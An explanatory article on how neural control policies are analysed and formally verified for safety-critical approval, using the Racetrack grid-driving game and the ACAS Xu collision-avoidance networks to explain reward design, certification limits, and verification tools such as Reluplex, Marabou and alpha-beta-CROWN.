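# Human-interpretable analysis of neural policies in safety-critical quality assurance

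## What is a neural policy, and what does quality assurance ask of it?

A neural policy is a neural network that chooses the next action of a controlled system, such as a car, an aircraft or a robot. At every step, it takes a description of the current situation as input and outputs an action. Such networks have mastered Atari games, Go and chess, and *DSMC Evaluation Stages* (2023), a paper on training them more safely, lists vehicle routing, robotics and autonomous driving among their later uses. A use is safety-critical when a wrong action can injure or kill. Safety-critical systems need approval before they go into service, and neural policies are difficult to approve because training produces a long list of numerical weights instead of rules that an engineer could check. Human-interpretable analysis of neural policies is an attempt to deal with this difficulty by combining automated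 analysis, which can cover far more situations than a person could watch, with presentations of the results that people can inspect and judge.

Much of this research has used a small driving game called Racetrack as a test case, and the game is simple enough to help define the basic terms.

### A car on a grid

Racetrack began as a pen-and-paper game in which a player steers a car along a track drawn on squared paper, from a start line to a goal line, without hitting a wall. *Analyzing neural network behavior through deep statistical model checking* (Gros, Hermanns and colleagues, 2022) uses a version in which four whole numbers describe the car: its position (x, y) on the grid and its velocity in each direction, in cells per step. At every step the driver picks one of nine accelerations, which change each of the two velocities by −1, 0 or +1. The car then moves in a straight line by its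 new velocity. The run ends in a crash if that line meets a wall or leaves the grid, and in a win if it meets the goal line first. The road is also slippery, so in the main experiments each acceleration fails with a probability of 20% and the car keeps its old velocity.

Suppose a car at (5, 5) is moving two cells to the right per step, and the driver chooses to slow down by one and veer up by one. With probability 0.8, the new velocity is (1, 1) and the car lands on (6, 6). With probability 0.2, the velocity stays at (2, 0) and the car lands on (7, 5). If (7, 5) is a wall, the choice carries a one-in-five risk of a crash that nothing the driver does at the next step can undo.

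Position and velocity together make up the *state* of the car, and the chosen acceleration is the *action*. A Markov decision process, or MDP, is a model that lists the states, the actions available in each, the probabilities of what each action leads to, and a starting state. The word "Markov" refers to an assumption: what happens next depends on the present state and action, and how the car got there makes no difference. An MDP leaves open which action the driver takes. A *policy* settles this with a rule that gives the action to take in each state. (In general a policy may also look back over the run so far, or choose at random. The finished Racetrack networks do neither.)

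Once a policy fixes every choice in the MDP, the MDP becomes a *Markov chain*, a model in which each state has one fixed set of probabilities for the next state. The probability of a crash from a given cell depends on those choices, so it has a single value only once they are fixed. An analyst can then compute or estimate that value.

The policy that drives the car in these experiments is a neural network with about 5,800 weights, which is tiny by current standards. It takes fifteen integers as input: the position, the velocity, the distance to the nearest wall in eight directions, and three measures of the distance to the goal. Two layers of 64 units each process these inputs, and the network outputs a score for each of nine possible accelerations. The car takes the acceleration with the highest score.

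Racetrack is a much simplified model of driving. In *Lab Conditions for Research on Explainable Automated Decisions*, Baier, Christakis and colleagues divide automated driving into perceiving the surroundings, predicting what others will do, and deciding how to move. Racetrack covers only the deciding. In its basic form it has no traffic, changing weather or fuel limits, and the car's position and speed are known exactly. They call it a toy example and recommend it as a laboratory to which researchers can add the missing features one at a time. A good result on Racetrack is therefore evidence about a method of analysis, but very little evidence about cars.

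### Training on rewards

Reinforcement learning is the usual way to obtain such a policy. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) describes an agent that acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each action, and learns a policy that maximizes the total reward. This total, called the *return*, is R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …, where R₁ is the reward after the first step and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The Racetrack networks were trained with a variant called deep Q-learning, in which the network outputs a score for each acceleration. The score estimates the return if the car takes that acceleration now and the highest-scoring ones from then on. When the car takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′, the training program compares the network's score for that action, Q(s, a),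 with r + γ·max Q(s′, a′), the reward plus the discounted best score in the new state. It then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the squared difference. The program also picks some actions at random, more often early in training, so that the car tries low-scoring actions too. It stores past steps and draws training examples from the store, because consecutive steps are too similar to make good examples on their own.

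For Racetrack, Gros and colleagues (2022) set the reward at 100 for reaching the goal and between −50 and −20 for a crash, with a discount factor of 0.99. Reaching the goal at step 20 is therefore worth about 83 points, and reaching it at step 100 about 37.

### Why a high reward is not the requirement

The people who have to approve the car care about *properties*, which are precisely stated requirements on its behaviour, rather than discounted points. The 2022 study uses two. The crash probability is the chance that the car eventually crashes, and the goal probability is the chance that it reaches the goal without crashing first. The goal probability is the stricter test, because a car that never moves avoids crashing but doesn't reach the goal.

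Training directly on the goal probability, with a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else, works badly. Gros, Müller and colleagues (2025) give two reasons in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Through Regret and State Restorations in Evaluation Stages*. Without discounting, the car gains nothing by arriving soon, so a policy can put off the goal or avoid it altogether. On a large map, an untrained car hardly ever reaches the goal, so the training program has almost nothing to learn from. Engineers therefore use a stand-in reward that is easier to learn from and that they hope will encourage roughly the same behavior.

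A policy can have a higher expected return than another and still crash more often. Suppose, with invented figures, that a fast policy reaches the goal at step 20 in 90% of runs and crashes at step 20 in the other 10%. A cautious policy needs 50 steps, succeeds in 99% of runs and crashes in 1%. With a crash penalty of 50, the fast policy has an expected return of about 70 and the cautious one about 60, so training would favour the fast policy even though it crashes ten times as often. The cautious policy has the higher return only if the penalty exceeds roughly 180.

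However, raising the penalty too far disrupts training. In the 2022 study, penalties above 50 produced policies that stood still or drove in circles. This makes sense because a parked car gets zero reward, which is better than the negative reward from repeated crashes, and early in training the car does little but crash. With penalties below 20, the policies tended to crash quickly. *Tracking the Race Between Deep Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Gros, Höller and colleagues, 2020) reports that training converged very poorly when the car was also penalized for every step. The values 100, −50 and 0.99 were therefore chosen to make training work, not to reflect how bad a crash is.

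Averaging causes a separate problem. Training maximises the average return over the situations the car meets, so a policy can score well and still drive badly on one stretch of road. *DSMC Evaluation Stages* gives the example of a child running in front of a car. This happens so rarely that it barely affects the average, yet it is serious enough that it could decide the approval. A crash probability is also an average, taken over many runs, but an analyst can compute it separately for each starting state and look at the worst.

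The 2020 study also tested whether a network could avoid these problems by copying a good driver, on a road where accelerations failed 10% of the time. It trained networks to imitate a search algorithm that finds the quickest route to the goal. These networks drove more dangerously than networks that had learned from rewards, although every decision they had copied was optimal for speed. The quickest route passes very close to the walls, which is fine for a driver who never makes a mistake, but networks trained by imitation make small ones.

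### Who asks the questions

Quality assurance means establishing whether a product meets its requirements and deciding what to do when it does not. Gros and colleagues (2022) intend their methods for certification authorities, for end users and engineers who take part in approval, and for the engineers who design the training. One person can have more than one of these roles, but the roles lead to different questions.

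An approving authority typically receives a network that another party has already trained. It needs to know how often the system fails and whether that rate is below the limit in the certification rules. It will also want to know how the failure rate changes when conditions are worse than in training. The stress test on Racetrack creates such conditions by raising the chance that an acceleration fails from 20% to 50%.

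The domain engineer, who knows the roads or the aircraft and has to fit the network into them, benefits more from knowing where it fails. A 5% crash probability from every cell of a track is a different problem from a 5% average concentrated in one bend, where a lower speed limit might be enough. Developers also need the location, so that they can start more training runs from the weak region, but above all they need to know why the failures happen there. Training may have rarely covered that part of the map, or the reward function may have rewarded a risky shortcut.

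For all of them, it also matters whether a better policy was possible. A car that heads straight for a long wall three cells away at five cells per step is going to crash, because the hardest braking only slows it to four. If the policy is at fault, the fault lies in its choice in an earlier state, where braking would still have helped. *Debugging a Policy*, a 2022 paper on testing neural policies, therefore counts a situation as a bug only if some other policy does better in it. *New Fuzzing Biases for Action Policy Testing* (Eisenhut, Schuler and colleagues, 2024) formalizes this idea for planning problems without chance: a state is a bug if the policy's run from there has a higher cost than the lowest-cost plan, and a run that never reaches the goal has infinite cost. Needless detours therefore count as bugs, as do failures to reach a reachable goal, but states from which no plan reaches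 the goal do not. A tester can show that a state is a bug by finding any lower-cost plan. Clearing the policy is harder, because it requires showing that no such plan exists.

When outcomes depend on chance, the comparison is between probabilities. On Racetrack maps of moderate size, a program can calculate the highest goal probability that any policy could achieve from a given state. The 2025 study calls the network's shortfall *regret*, R(s) = E*(s) − E(s), where E(s) is the network's result from state s on some measure, such as the goal probability, and E*(s) is the best possible result. If the best policy reaches the goal from some icy cell in 70 runs out of 100 and the network does so in 65, retraining can remove at most 5 of the network's 35 failures, because even the best policy fails in 30 runs. When the best possible result is unknown, Gros and colleagues instead use the best result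 recorded so far from similar states, which may be too high or too low.

In the stress test with 50% noise, even the best possible policy sometimes fails to reach the goal. So even if the shortfall were measured perfectly, somebody would still have to judge whether the test was too harsh or the network too weak. Baier and colleagues raise the same issue for individual crashes, where an inspector wants to separate those due mainly to a bad decision from those due mainly to the slippery road.

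### Opening a policy to people

Software can check part of this automatically. *Formal verification* proves by computation that a property holds for every case a model covers, or else finds a *counterexample*, an input or run on which the property fails. Where a proof takes too much computation, simulation can estimate how often the property holds and how large the error in that estimate is likely to be. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) describes this as statistical evidence. Both kinds of result are only as good as the model. A proof about Racetrack can cover every position and speed on the map, but not the effect of a dirty camera lens, which the model leaves out.

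People must decide whether the model resembles the road, whether the property was the right one and what to repair first, and they need some understanding of the policy to do so. *Interpretability* is how well a person can work out what a system does and why, either from the system itself or from an account of it. An *explanation* is such an account, and it can cover the system's behaviour as a whole or a single decision. An explanation can be clear and still be wrong, so researchers also use the term *fidelity* for how closely an explanation matches what the network does.

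Saulières reviews more than 250 papers on explaining reinforcement learning policies and finds no agreed way to classify the methods. He sorts them by what they explain (the whole policy, one run or one action) and by how they explain it. For quality assurance, a coarser grouping by what each method does to the network is enough.

The least intrusive approach shows the policy's behaviour without examining the inside of the network. An analyst can draw the paths of many runs, colour each cell of the map by its crash risk, or pick out a few revealing situations. This works well for showing how often and where the policy fails, but the viewer has to guess the reasons from the pattern.

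Another approach uses a readable policy, such as a decision tree or a short program. Some researchers train this policy directly, instead of a network. Others keep the network and train a readable *surrogate policy* to imitate it. Saulières counts 54 works of the first kind and 34 of the second, and half of those 34 use decision trees. The 2022 Racetrack study includes a readable, handwritten policy: brake if a wall is near, otherwise accelerate towards the goal. This policy's probability of reaching the goal is moderately lower than that of the best networks. If the network still drives the car, what the reader learns from a surrogate applies to the car only as far as the surrogate matches the network.

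The remaining approach keeps the network and tries to explain how it chooses an action. An engineer might ask which of the fifteen inputs led the network to favour braking, what the units in the hidden layers respond to, or what would have had to be different for the car to accelerate instead. An answer to the last question is a *counterfactual explanation*, which is easy to check by feeding the altered state to the network and seeing which action it chooses. Confirming what a hidden unit responds to takes much more work.

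## Why can a neural policy not be approved by reading it?

Engineers approve conventional safety-critical software partly by reading it. Aviation has especially detailed rules for this in DO-178, the guidance document developers follow to get airborne software approved. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen et al., 2001) explains that its checks are meant to show that the software does everything it was intended to do, correctly, and nothing else. Developers review the code, trace each requirement to the lines that meet it, and measure how much of the code their tests have run. All of these checks provide little assurance when the code is a neural network.

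### Checking a handwritten policy

Suppose a programmer writes a Racetrack policy by hand: if the car is moving and a wall is less than four cells ahead, brake; otherwise accelerate towards the goal. A reviewer can find a fault in this rule without running it. A car moving at five cells per step, braking as hard as it can, still covers 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10 cells before it stops, so the four-cell threshold is too short.

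Developers following DO-178 trace every line of code to a requirement and every requirement to code, according to *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (2023). Here the braking half of the rule serves the requirement not to crash, and the other half serves the requirement to reach the goal. If the program also contained a line that switched off the brakes on every hundredth step, the reviewer would find no requirement for it and would ask why it was there.

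Coverage measures how thoroughly the tests exercise the code. If every test keeps the car far from the walls, the braking instruction never runs, and a coverage tool reports the gap. The strictest common measure, modified condition/decision coverage, requires tests in which each condition changes the outcome by itself. Three tests achieve this for the rule above: a moving car near a wall brakes, a stationary car near a wall accelerates, and a moving car far from a wall accelerates. The edition of DO-178 that Hayhurst and colleagues explain in their tutorial requires this measure only for the most critical class of software, and NASA asks for 100% coverage by this measure in its safety-critical code. Developers rely on coverage because they cannot test every possible input and because, according to the tutorial, statistical methods that work well for physical devices do not apply to software.

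### The same checks on a network

In the Racetrack network, each of the 64 units in the first layer multiplies the 15 inputs by its own weights, sums the results and adds another number, its *bias*. It then applies the function max(0, x), which leaves a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. Such a unit is called a *rectified linear unit*, or ReLU. The second layer does the same with the 64 outputs of the first, and the final layer combines the results into nine scores. The first layer has 15 × 64 weights and 64 biases, or 1,024 numbers. The second has 64 × 64 + 64 = 4,160 and the last has 64 × 9 + 9 = 585, for a total of 5,769.

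A reviewer can read the program that performs these calculations. In the tool Gros and colleagues built for their 2022 study, this program loads the weights and biases from a file and passes the inputs through the layers. The code is simple and may be free of errors, but it would be the same for a network that steered into every wall, because the difference between good and bad driving lies in the 5,769 weights and biases.

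A developer can trace the requirement "do not crash" to the network as a whole, but not to particular weights, because the crash penalty influenced all of them during training. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), which compares aviation certification with AI governance, quotes a European report on neural networks in aviation: "the link between requirements and implementation is statistical rather than deterministic." The paper adds that AI systems may give different outputs for identical inputs, which is true of models that pick their outputs partly at random. The finished Racetrack network, however, always gives the same nine scores for the same state, so unpredictable output does not explain why a reviewer can't approve it by reading it. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer give a better explanation in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. They write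 that a trained model responds consistently, but its logic comes from correlations in the training data and not from requirements that a person wrote.

Coverage fails in the opposite way, because it is too easy to achieve. Every input passes through every layer, so a single test case may run all of the code and reach 100% coverage, as Bezzecchi and colleagues note. The only branch in the Racetrack calculation is the choice inside max(0, x), and one test normally takes both sides of it, since some units output a positive value and others output zero.

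A stricter measure could count the combinations of hidden units that are on and off. In any one combination, each unit either passes on its sum or contributes nothing, so the network reduces to a linear rule in which each score is a weighted sum of the 15 inputs plus a constant. A different combination generally gives a different rule, much like a branch of an ordinary program. With 128 hidden units, there are at most 2¹²⁸ combinations, or about 3 × 10³⁸.

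The car can reach only a tiny fraction of these patterns. One standard Racetrack map has 30 × 33 = 990 cells. A car that starts from rest can increase its speed in each direction by at most one per step, so reaching a speed of eight takes at least 1 + 2 + … + 8 = 36 cells, which is longer than either side of the map. Each velocity component therefore lies between −7 and 7, which gives at most 990 × 15 × 15 = 222,750 states. Each state produces one pattern, so the network uses at most 222,750 patterns on this map.

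A computer could go through all the patterns. But no requirement corresponds to a particular pattern, so finding a pattern that the tests had missed would not show the tester what was wrong or what to test next. The computer could also print the policy as a complete table, with one row for each state and the action the network takes there, but the reader would still have to work out whether those 222,750 choices result in safe driving.

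### Weights without meanings of their own

Some opacity has simpler causes. In *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), the information scholar Jenna Burrell separates three kinds: a company may keep its system secret, the people affected may lack the training to read code, or the system may work in a way that does not match how people reason, at a scale they cannot follow. Publishing the Racetrack weights would remove the secrecy, and an expert reader would have the training, but the mismatch with human reasoning would remain.

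In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) provides terms for analysing this remaining opacity. A model is *simulatable* if a person can work through its whole calculation in a reasonable time. It is *decomposable* if each input, weight and step has an intuitive meaning. A model can be decomposable without being simulatable. For example, a very large decision tree may have a clear question at every fork and still be too big to take in. Lipton argues that such a tree could be less transparent than a compact neural network.

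The weights of the Racetrack network have no intuitive meaning, although its inputs do. If all the incoming weights and the bias of any hidden unit are multiplied by ten, and all its outgoing weights are divided by ten, the car drives exactly as before. The unit's output is ten times as large, but the smaller outgoing weights cancel the increase. A weight of 0.4 can thus become 4 without changing the network's behaviour, so a reviewer cannot learn anything about the driving from the size of a weight alone.

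The linear rules connect the inputs directly to the scores, but Lipton warns that even the weights of linear models can mislead. In his example, vaccination may appear to raise or lower the risk of flu depending on whether the model also includes age and immune deficiency. Racetrack has a similar problem. Three of its inputs are the horizontal distance to the goal, the vertical distance, and their sum. If the goal lies above and to the right, adding 1 to the weight of the sum and subtracting 1 from the weights of both distances leaves every score unchanged. The same is true for any other amount, so the weight of the sum doesn't tell an engineer how much the total distance matters to the network. Groups of units may still carry information that specialized methods can recover, but an engineer cannot find it by reading the weights one by one.

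### Too much to work through by hand

Simulating the Racetrack network by hand would take too long. One decision requires 960 + 4,096 + 576 = 5,632 multiplications. At ten seconds each, a person would need almost sixteen hours to work out the car's next acceleration, and about thirteen days without a break for a run of 20 steps. The printed table is much faster for a single decision, because the reader only has to look up one row. Lipton makes the same distinction for decision trees, where following one path can be quick even though the whole tree is enormous. However, an approving authority needs to examine the whole policy, because it has to rule out bad decisions in states that nobody has looked up.

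Many of the controllers now under development are far larger. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to judge robot behaviour, describes rapid scaling in vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into movements. GR00T N1, which NVIDIA released for humanoid robots in 2025, has 2.2 billion parameters (weights and biases) according to its paper, about 380,000 times as many as the Racetrack network. NVIDIA's driving model Alpamayo-R1, from the same year, came in versions with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Even if a robot model used each of 2.2 billion weights only once per decision, calculating one decision by hand would take about 700 years. The table is not an option either, because nobody can list all the images a camera might record.

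Some candidates for approval are smaller, such as the compact network from Collins Aerospace, described by Bezzecchi and colleagues, that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. But even the small Racetrack network cannot be understood by reading it. The main disadvantage of larger models is therefore that they rule out methods that still work on a small network, such as checking every state by computer.

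### How small errors grow over a run

Even a person who could judge each decision separately might approve a policy that crashes. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, point out that a policy helps determine which states it encounters. An image classifier that mislabels one photograph still gets the same next photograph, but a car that accelerates when it should not has to make its next decision from a different place and at a different speed.

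Suppose the car is travelling at five cells per step in a corridor too narrow to turn, with 18 free cells ahead, and ignore the slippery road. If it keeps its speed, it moves five cells and has 13 left, which is safe because it needs only 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10 to stop. If it accelerates by one, it moves six cells and has 12 left, but now needs 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 15. Even if it brakes as hard as possible, it crashes on the fourth braking step. A reviewer who examined only those four braking decisions would find nothing wrong with them, because the mistake was the single unit of acceleration before them.

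Errors can also lead to more errors. Suppose, for illustration, that a policy picks a bad action in 1% of steps and that a run lasts 50 steps. If it always recovers immediately, it makes an average of 0.5 bad choices per run. If instead the first bad choice takes it into unfamiliar states where all its later choices are bad too, the average rises to about 11. For a run of 100 steps, the average more than triples, to about 37. Policies trained by imitation are especially prone to this, because a skilled demonstrator, such as an expert driver, rarely gets into trouble and so provides few examples of how to get out of it.

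Errors do not always compound, because a policy can correct itself, for example by braking harder after braking slightly late. Engineers let a controller observe the results of its actions so that it can make such corrections. Whether errors grow or shrink depends on both the policy and the road, so nobody can tell from the weights alone. Marzari and colleagues warn that a policy can withstand small disturbances at every step and still become unsafe over a long run. Computers can check more than people can, but even proving a property of a single decision over a range of inputs is NP-hard, so the computing time may grow exponentially with network size.

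### Are ordinary programs and human drivers any easier to read?

It is also impossible to work through a large conventional program by hand or to read a pilot's brain. Lipton observes that people have none of the forms of transparency he describes, and that they may explain a decision differently from how they reached it. If opacity ruled out approval, it would seem to rule out much of the software and most of the people that transport already relies on.

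No reader has to hold a whole program in mind, because programmers divide it into parts with stated purposes. One reviewer can check the function that computes stopping distances without knowing the rest of the program, and others can then rely on that function. The hidden units of the Racetrack network have no stated purposes, so a reviewer has nothing to check each one against.

This reply is right about well-organized programs, but the difference between programs and networks is smaller than it suggests. Old code whose purposes nobody recorded is hard to review for much the same reason as a network, and parts that work correctly on their own can fail in combination. A network can also be one part of a larger system, where it has a stated purpose and a conventional program limits what it can do. Engineers can then read everything around the network and check its outputs against that purpose,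 but they still cannot divide the network into parts and approve those one at a time.

Authorities license drivers and pilots largely on how they perform, which is a good argument for judging a neural policy by its behaviour too, but a weaker one for giving it an equally short test. A driving examiner has enough experience with other people to assume that a candidate who stops for a pedestrian in a red coat will also stop for one in a blue coat. Such assumptions are not safe for neural networks. Lipton cites image classifiers that mislabel a picture after changes too small for a person to see. Whether machines should meet a stricter standard than people is a separate dispute, but even an equal standard would require testing a neural policy in far more situations than a driving examiner covers.

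## What can formal verification prove about a neural policy?

On Racetrack, a computer can check every decision by running the network on all 222,750 states. It can't do this when an input is continuous, such as the distance between two aircraft, so formal verification tools reason about whole regions of inputs at once.

### Checking one decision

To check a single decision, an engineer specifies a set of inputs, such as every sensor reading within a small distance of a given one, and a forbidden output, such as "accelerate". A verification tool then searches the set for an input that makes the network produce the forbidden output. If it finds one, anyone can confirm the counterexample by running the network on it. If it proves that none exists, the network will not produce the forbidden output for any input in the set. The tool may also run out of time and give no answer. Marzari and colleagues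 call this kind of check *step-wise* verification and consider it the most mature way to verify learned policies.

Take a policy with a single input x between 0 and 1 and two actions, accelerating and braking. Suppose the network's score for accelerating minus its score for braking is

y = ReLU(x) − 2 ReLU(x − 0.5) − 0.6.

The policy accelerates when y is positive, and the engineer wants a proof that it never does.

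The simplest method, interval arithmetic, passes a lower and an upper limit through the network. ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1. ReLU(x − 0.5) lies between 0 and 0.5, so twice that lies between 0 and 1. The upper limit for y combines the largest first term with the smallest second term, which gives 1 − 0 − 0.6 = 0.4. The lower limit is 0 − 1 − 0.6 = −1.6. These limits allow y to be positive or negative, so the calculation doesn't determine its sign. The upper limit is too high because interval arithmetic ignores that both terms depend on the same x. The first term reaches 1 only at x = 1, but the second is 0 only when x is at most 0.5.

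Splitting the range at x = 0.5 solves the problem. On the left, the second unit outputs zero, so y = x − 0.6, which is at most −0.1. On the right, the second unit is on, so y = x − 2(x − 0.5) − 0.6 = 0.4 − x, which is also at most −0.1. The policy therefore always brakes. This proof needs the algebra as well as the split, because plain interval arithmetic on the right half would still give an upper limit of 0.4.

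More advanced tools track such dependencies by using straight lines as limits instead of fixed numbers. This is the basis of alpha-beta-CROWN, a program from a team led at the University of Illinois. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) ranks it first among 13 tools. In the example, ReLU(x − 0.5) never falls below the line α(x − 0.5), whatever slope α between 0 and 1 the tool chooses, so y ≤ x − 2α(x − 0.5) − 0.6. A slope of 0 or 1 again gives the useless limit of 0.4. But with a slope of one half, x cancels out and the limit is −0.1, which proves the property without any split.

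The "alpha" in the tool's name refers to its search for good slopes, which it adjusts gradually, much as training adjusts weights. If the best limits it finds are still too loose, the tool picks a unit and calculates new limits separately for the cases where that unit is on and off. It repeats this procedure, called *branch and bound*, until it has settled every case or runs out of time.

### Solving for a counterexample

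Another approach treats the search for a counterexample as a system of equations and inequalities. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) represents each hidden unit by two variables, the weighted sum that goes into the ReLU and the value that comes out. The simplex method, a standard procedure for linear constraints, can handle the weighted sums efficiently because they are linear equations, but the ReLU rule that links each pair of variables is not linear.

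Splitting every unit into an "on" case and an "off" case would give a network with 300 hidden units up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, so Reluplex puts off splitting. It starts from values that may break some of the ReLU rules and repairs the broken rules one at a time. It splits a unit only after repairing it five times. It also tightens the limits on the variables as it goes, which often shows that a unit must be on or off for every input in the set. Katz and colleagues report that after splits on about 10% of the units, the tighter limits often determined whether each remaining unit was on or off.

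Reluplex developed into a tool called Marabou. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes a version that, by default, replaces the original repair procedure with a different search. It adds up how far the current values are from satisfying each ReLU constraint and tries to reduce the total to zero. It also calculates linear bounds each time it opens a new case, so constraint solving and bound propagation now overlap considerably.

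### Why an exact answer can take so long

Better engineering has made these tools much faster, but some networks will probably always take too long to verify. Katz and colleagues prove that the verification problem is *NP-complete*. This means that a proposed counterexample is easy to check, but finding one is at least as hard as solving a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. In 3-SAT, the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list, where a clause looks like "A or B or not C". In the worst case, the time that every known method needs grows exponentially with the number of variables.

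The proof shows how to turn any such puzzle into a network. Each variable becomes an input, with 1 for true and 0 for false. "Not C" becomes 1 − C. A clause with the three values a, b and c becomes

1 − max(0, 1 − (a + b + c)),

which equals 1 if at least one of the values is 1, and 0 if all of them are 0. The last layer adds up the clauses. If the puzzle has 50 clauses, the network can output 50 only if some input satisfies them all. (A few extra units rule out inputs such as 0.5.) A tool that could quickly decide whether any network can produce a given output would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly too, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

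This result concerns the worst case, and many real networks are far easier to verify. Verification time also depends heavily on the size of the input set. In one test by Katz and colleagues, Reluplex checked whether a network's advice stays the same when its inputs change by up to δ. For one starting point, the proof took 6 seconds with δ = 0.01, 22 minutes with δ = 0.05 and about four hours with δ = 0.1.

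### The aircraft networks of 2017

The network in that test belonged to a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Its developers had stored the advice in a table of more than 2 GB, which raised concerns that certified avionics hardware might not have enough memory. As a possible replacement, they trained 45 networks that together take up less than 3 MB. Each network has 300 hidden units and five inputs, which are the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The network scores five advisories (clear of conflict, weak left, strong left, weak right and strong right), and the system issues the one with the lowest score.

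Earlier certification work included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but simulations cannot rule out a bad advisory between the tested points. Katz and colleagues checked ten properties with Reluplex.

| Property | Networks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder distant and much slower: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | 41 proofs, 4 timeouts |
| Similar situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | 1 proof, 35 counterexamples |
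| Intruder directly ahead: never "clear of conflict" (two properties) | 42 for each | 84 proofs |
| Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | proof |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | timeout |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | counterexample |
| Consistent advice in a given region (three properties) | 1 for each | 3 proofs |

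In total, Reluplex produced 130 proofs, 36 counterexamples and 5 timeouts. The 41 proofs in the first row took an average of 2.7 hours each, and one of the single-network proofs took about 50 hours. The counterexample in the second-to-last row was an input on which the network disagreed with the original table. Simulations had already revealed this discrepancy, so verification mainly added the proofs here.

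### What the tools can handle today

Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report 8 teams and 25 sets of test problems. The 2026 competition grew to 11 teams and 30 sets, with 553 networks and 3,618 queries. It still includes the ACAS Xu networks, but now allows only 116 seconds per query.

The largest of these networks, an image classifier called VGGNet-16, has 138 million parameters, about 10,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network. But its queries concern small changes to single photographs, in some cases to a single pixel. The networks are far smaller when queries cover every state a controller could be in. One set of such problems, for control tasks with two to six state variables, uses networks with 1,000 to 4,000 parameters. Transformers, the architecture behind current language models and many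 robot models, are also hard to verify, so the image transformers proposed for the competition were cut down to two or three layers.

Some queries remain unsolved even on moderately sized networks. Ladner and colleagues describe a test of the verifier alpha-beta-CROWN on six image classifiers trained to be easier to verify. The verifier exceeded the limit of 1,000 seconds per query on 2,994 of 60,000 queries (5%), and on 14% of the queries for the worst network.

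Marzari and colleagues compare verification tools for learned policies on small control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart and landing a simulated spacecraft. Tools based on bound propagation consistently do better than exact solvers as the number of queries grows. These queries cover sensor noise at a single decision. The survey found no standard set of test problems for whole runs.

Verification tools can themselves contain errors. Reluplex uses rounded arithmetic for speed, and Katz and colleagues acknowledge that their safeguards against rounding errors do not guarantee a correct answer. Marabou can write out its reasoning for a "no counterexample" result for a separate, simpler program to check, although the 2024 version supports this for only some of its features. The competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a right one. It also includes networks whose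 designers deliberately made counterexamples hard to find, to catch tools that wrongly claim a proof. Such independent checks may become more important as the tools change. Developers built *vibecheck*, the 2026 runner-up, in two months with an AI coding assistant.

### From one decision to a whole run

The ACAS Xu proofs show that the networks give certain advice in certain situations, but not that an aircraft following the advice avoids a collision. Katz and colleagues leave that for future work. A proof about a whole run also needs a model of how the aircraft moves.

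If the number of states is finite and not too large, a computer can follow the policy into every state it can reach. Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, start from the initial state, query the network for its action, add every state that this action can lead to, and continue until no new states appear. The result is a Markov chain, from which the model checker Storm calculates the probability of a collision. The method is limited by the number of states but not by the size of the network, since it only needs the network's outputs. In a game where the policy must avoid obstacles, the Markov chain had 15,625 states and 892,165 transitions. Building and checking it took 22 minutes and gave an 84% probability of a collision within 100 steps.

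When positions and speeds are continuous, tools calculate *reachable sets*. They start from a region of possible initial states, find a region that contains every state the system could be in one step later, and repeat this for each following step. If none of the first 50 regions contains an unsafe state, no run from the initial region can fail within 50 steps.

These regions tend to become too large. Suppose a car is up to 1 metre to the left or right of the centre of its lane, and at every step the policy steers to halve the car's offset. After five steps, the car is within about 3 centimetres of the centre. But a crude tool treats the offset and the correction as unrelated, so it combines an offset of up to 1 metre with a correction of up to half a metre in either direction and calculates that the car could be 1.5 metres off after the first step. After five steps, the calculated region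 extends 7.6 metres to each side, so the proof fails even though the policy is safe. Better tools keep the link between offset and correction, as the straight-line limits did above, and split the initial region into smaller pieces. The excess still grows with the length of the run, according to Marzari and colleagues, and more splitting takes more time.

For policies that choose their actions at random, *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) divides each region into parts and calculates lower and upper limits on the probability of each action in each part. It then uses these to calculate limits on the probability of failure over a fixed number of steps.

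**Predicate abstraction.** Vinzent, Hoffmann and colleagues define regions by *predicates* instead of boxes of numbers. A predicate is a statement that is true or false in a given state, such as "the wall is less than four cells away" or "the speed is at least three". All states in which the same predicates are true form one abstract state. Their tool links abstract state A to abstract state B if the policy's action in at least one state of A leads to a state in B. If no chain of links leads from the start to an unsafe abstract state, the policy is safe.

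If such a chain exists, the policy may still be safe. With the single predicate "the wall is at least four cells away", a car at speed one and a car at speed six belong to the same abstract state. The fast car is bound to crash, so there is a chain to a crash even if the policy never drives that fast near a wall. The method therefore depends on good predicates. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2023) reports that the 2022 version worked better than predicate abstraction that ignores the policy, but that people had to supply the predicates.

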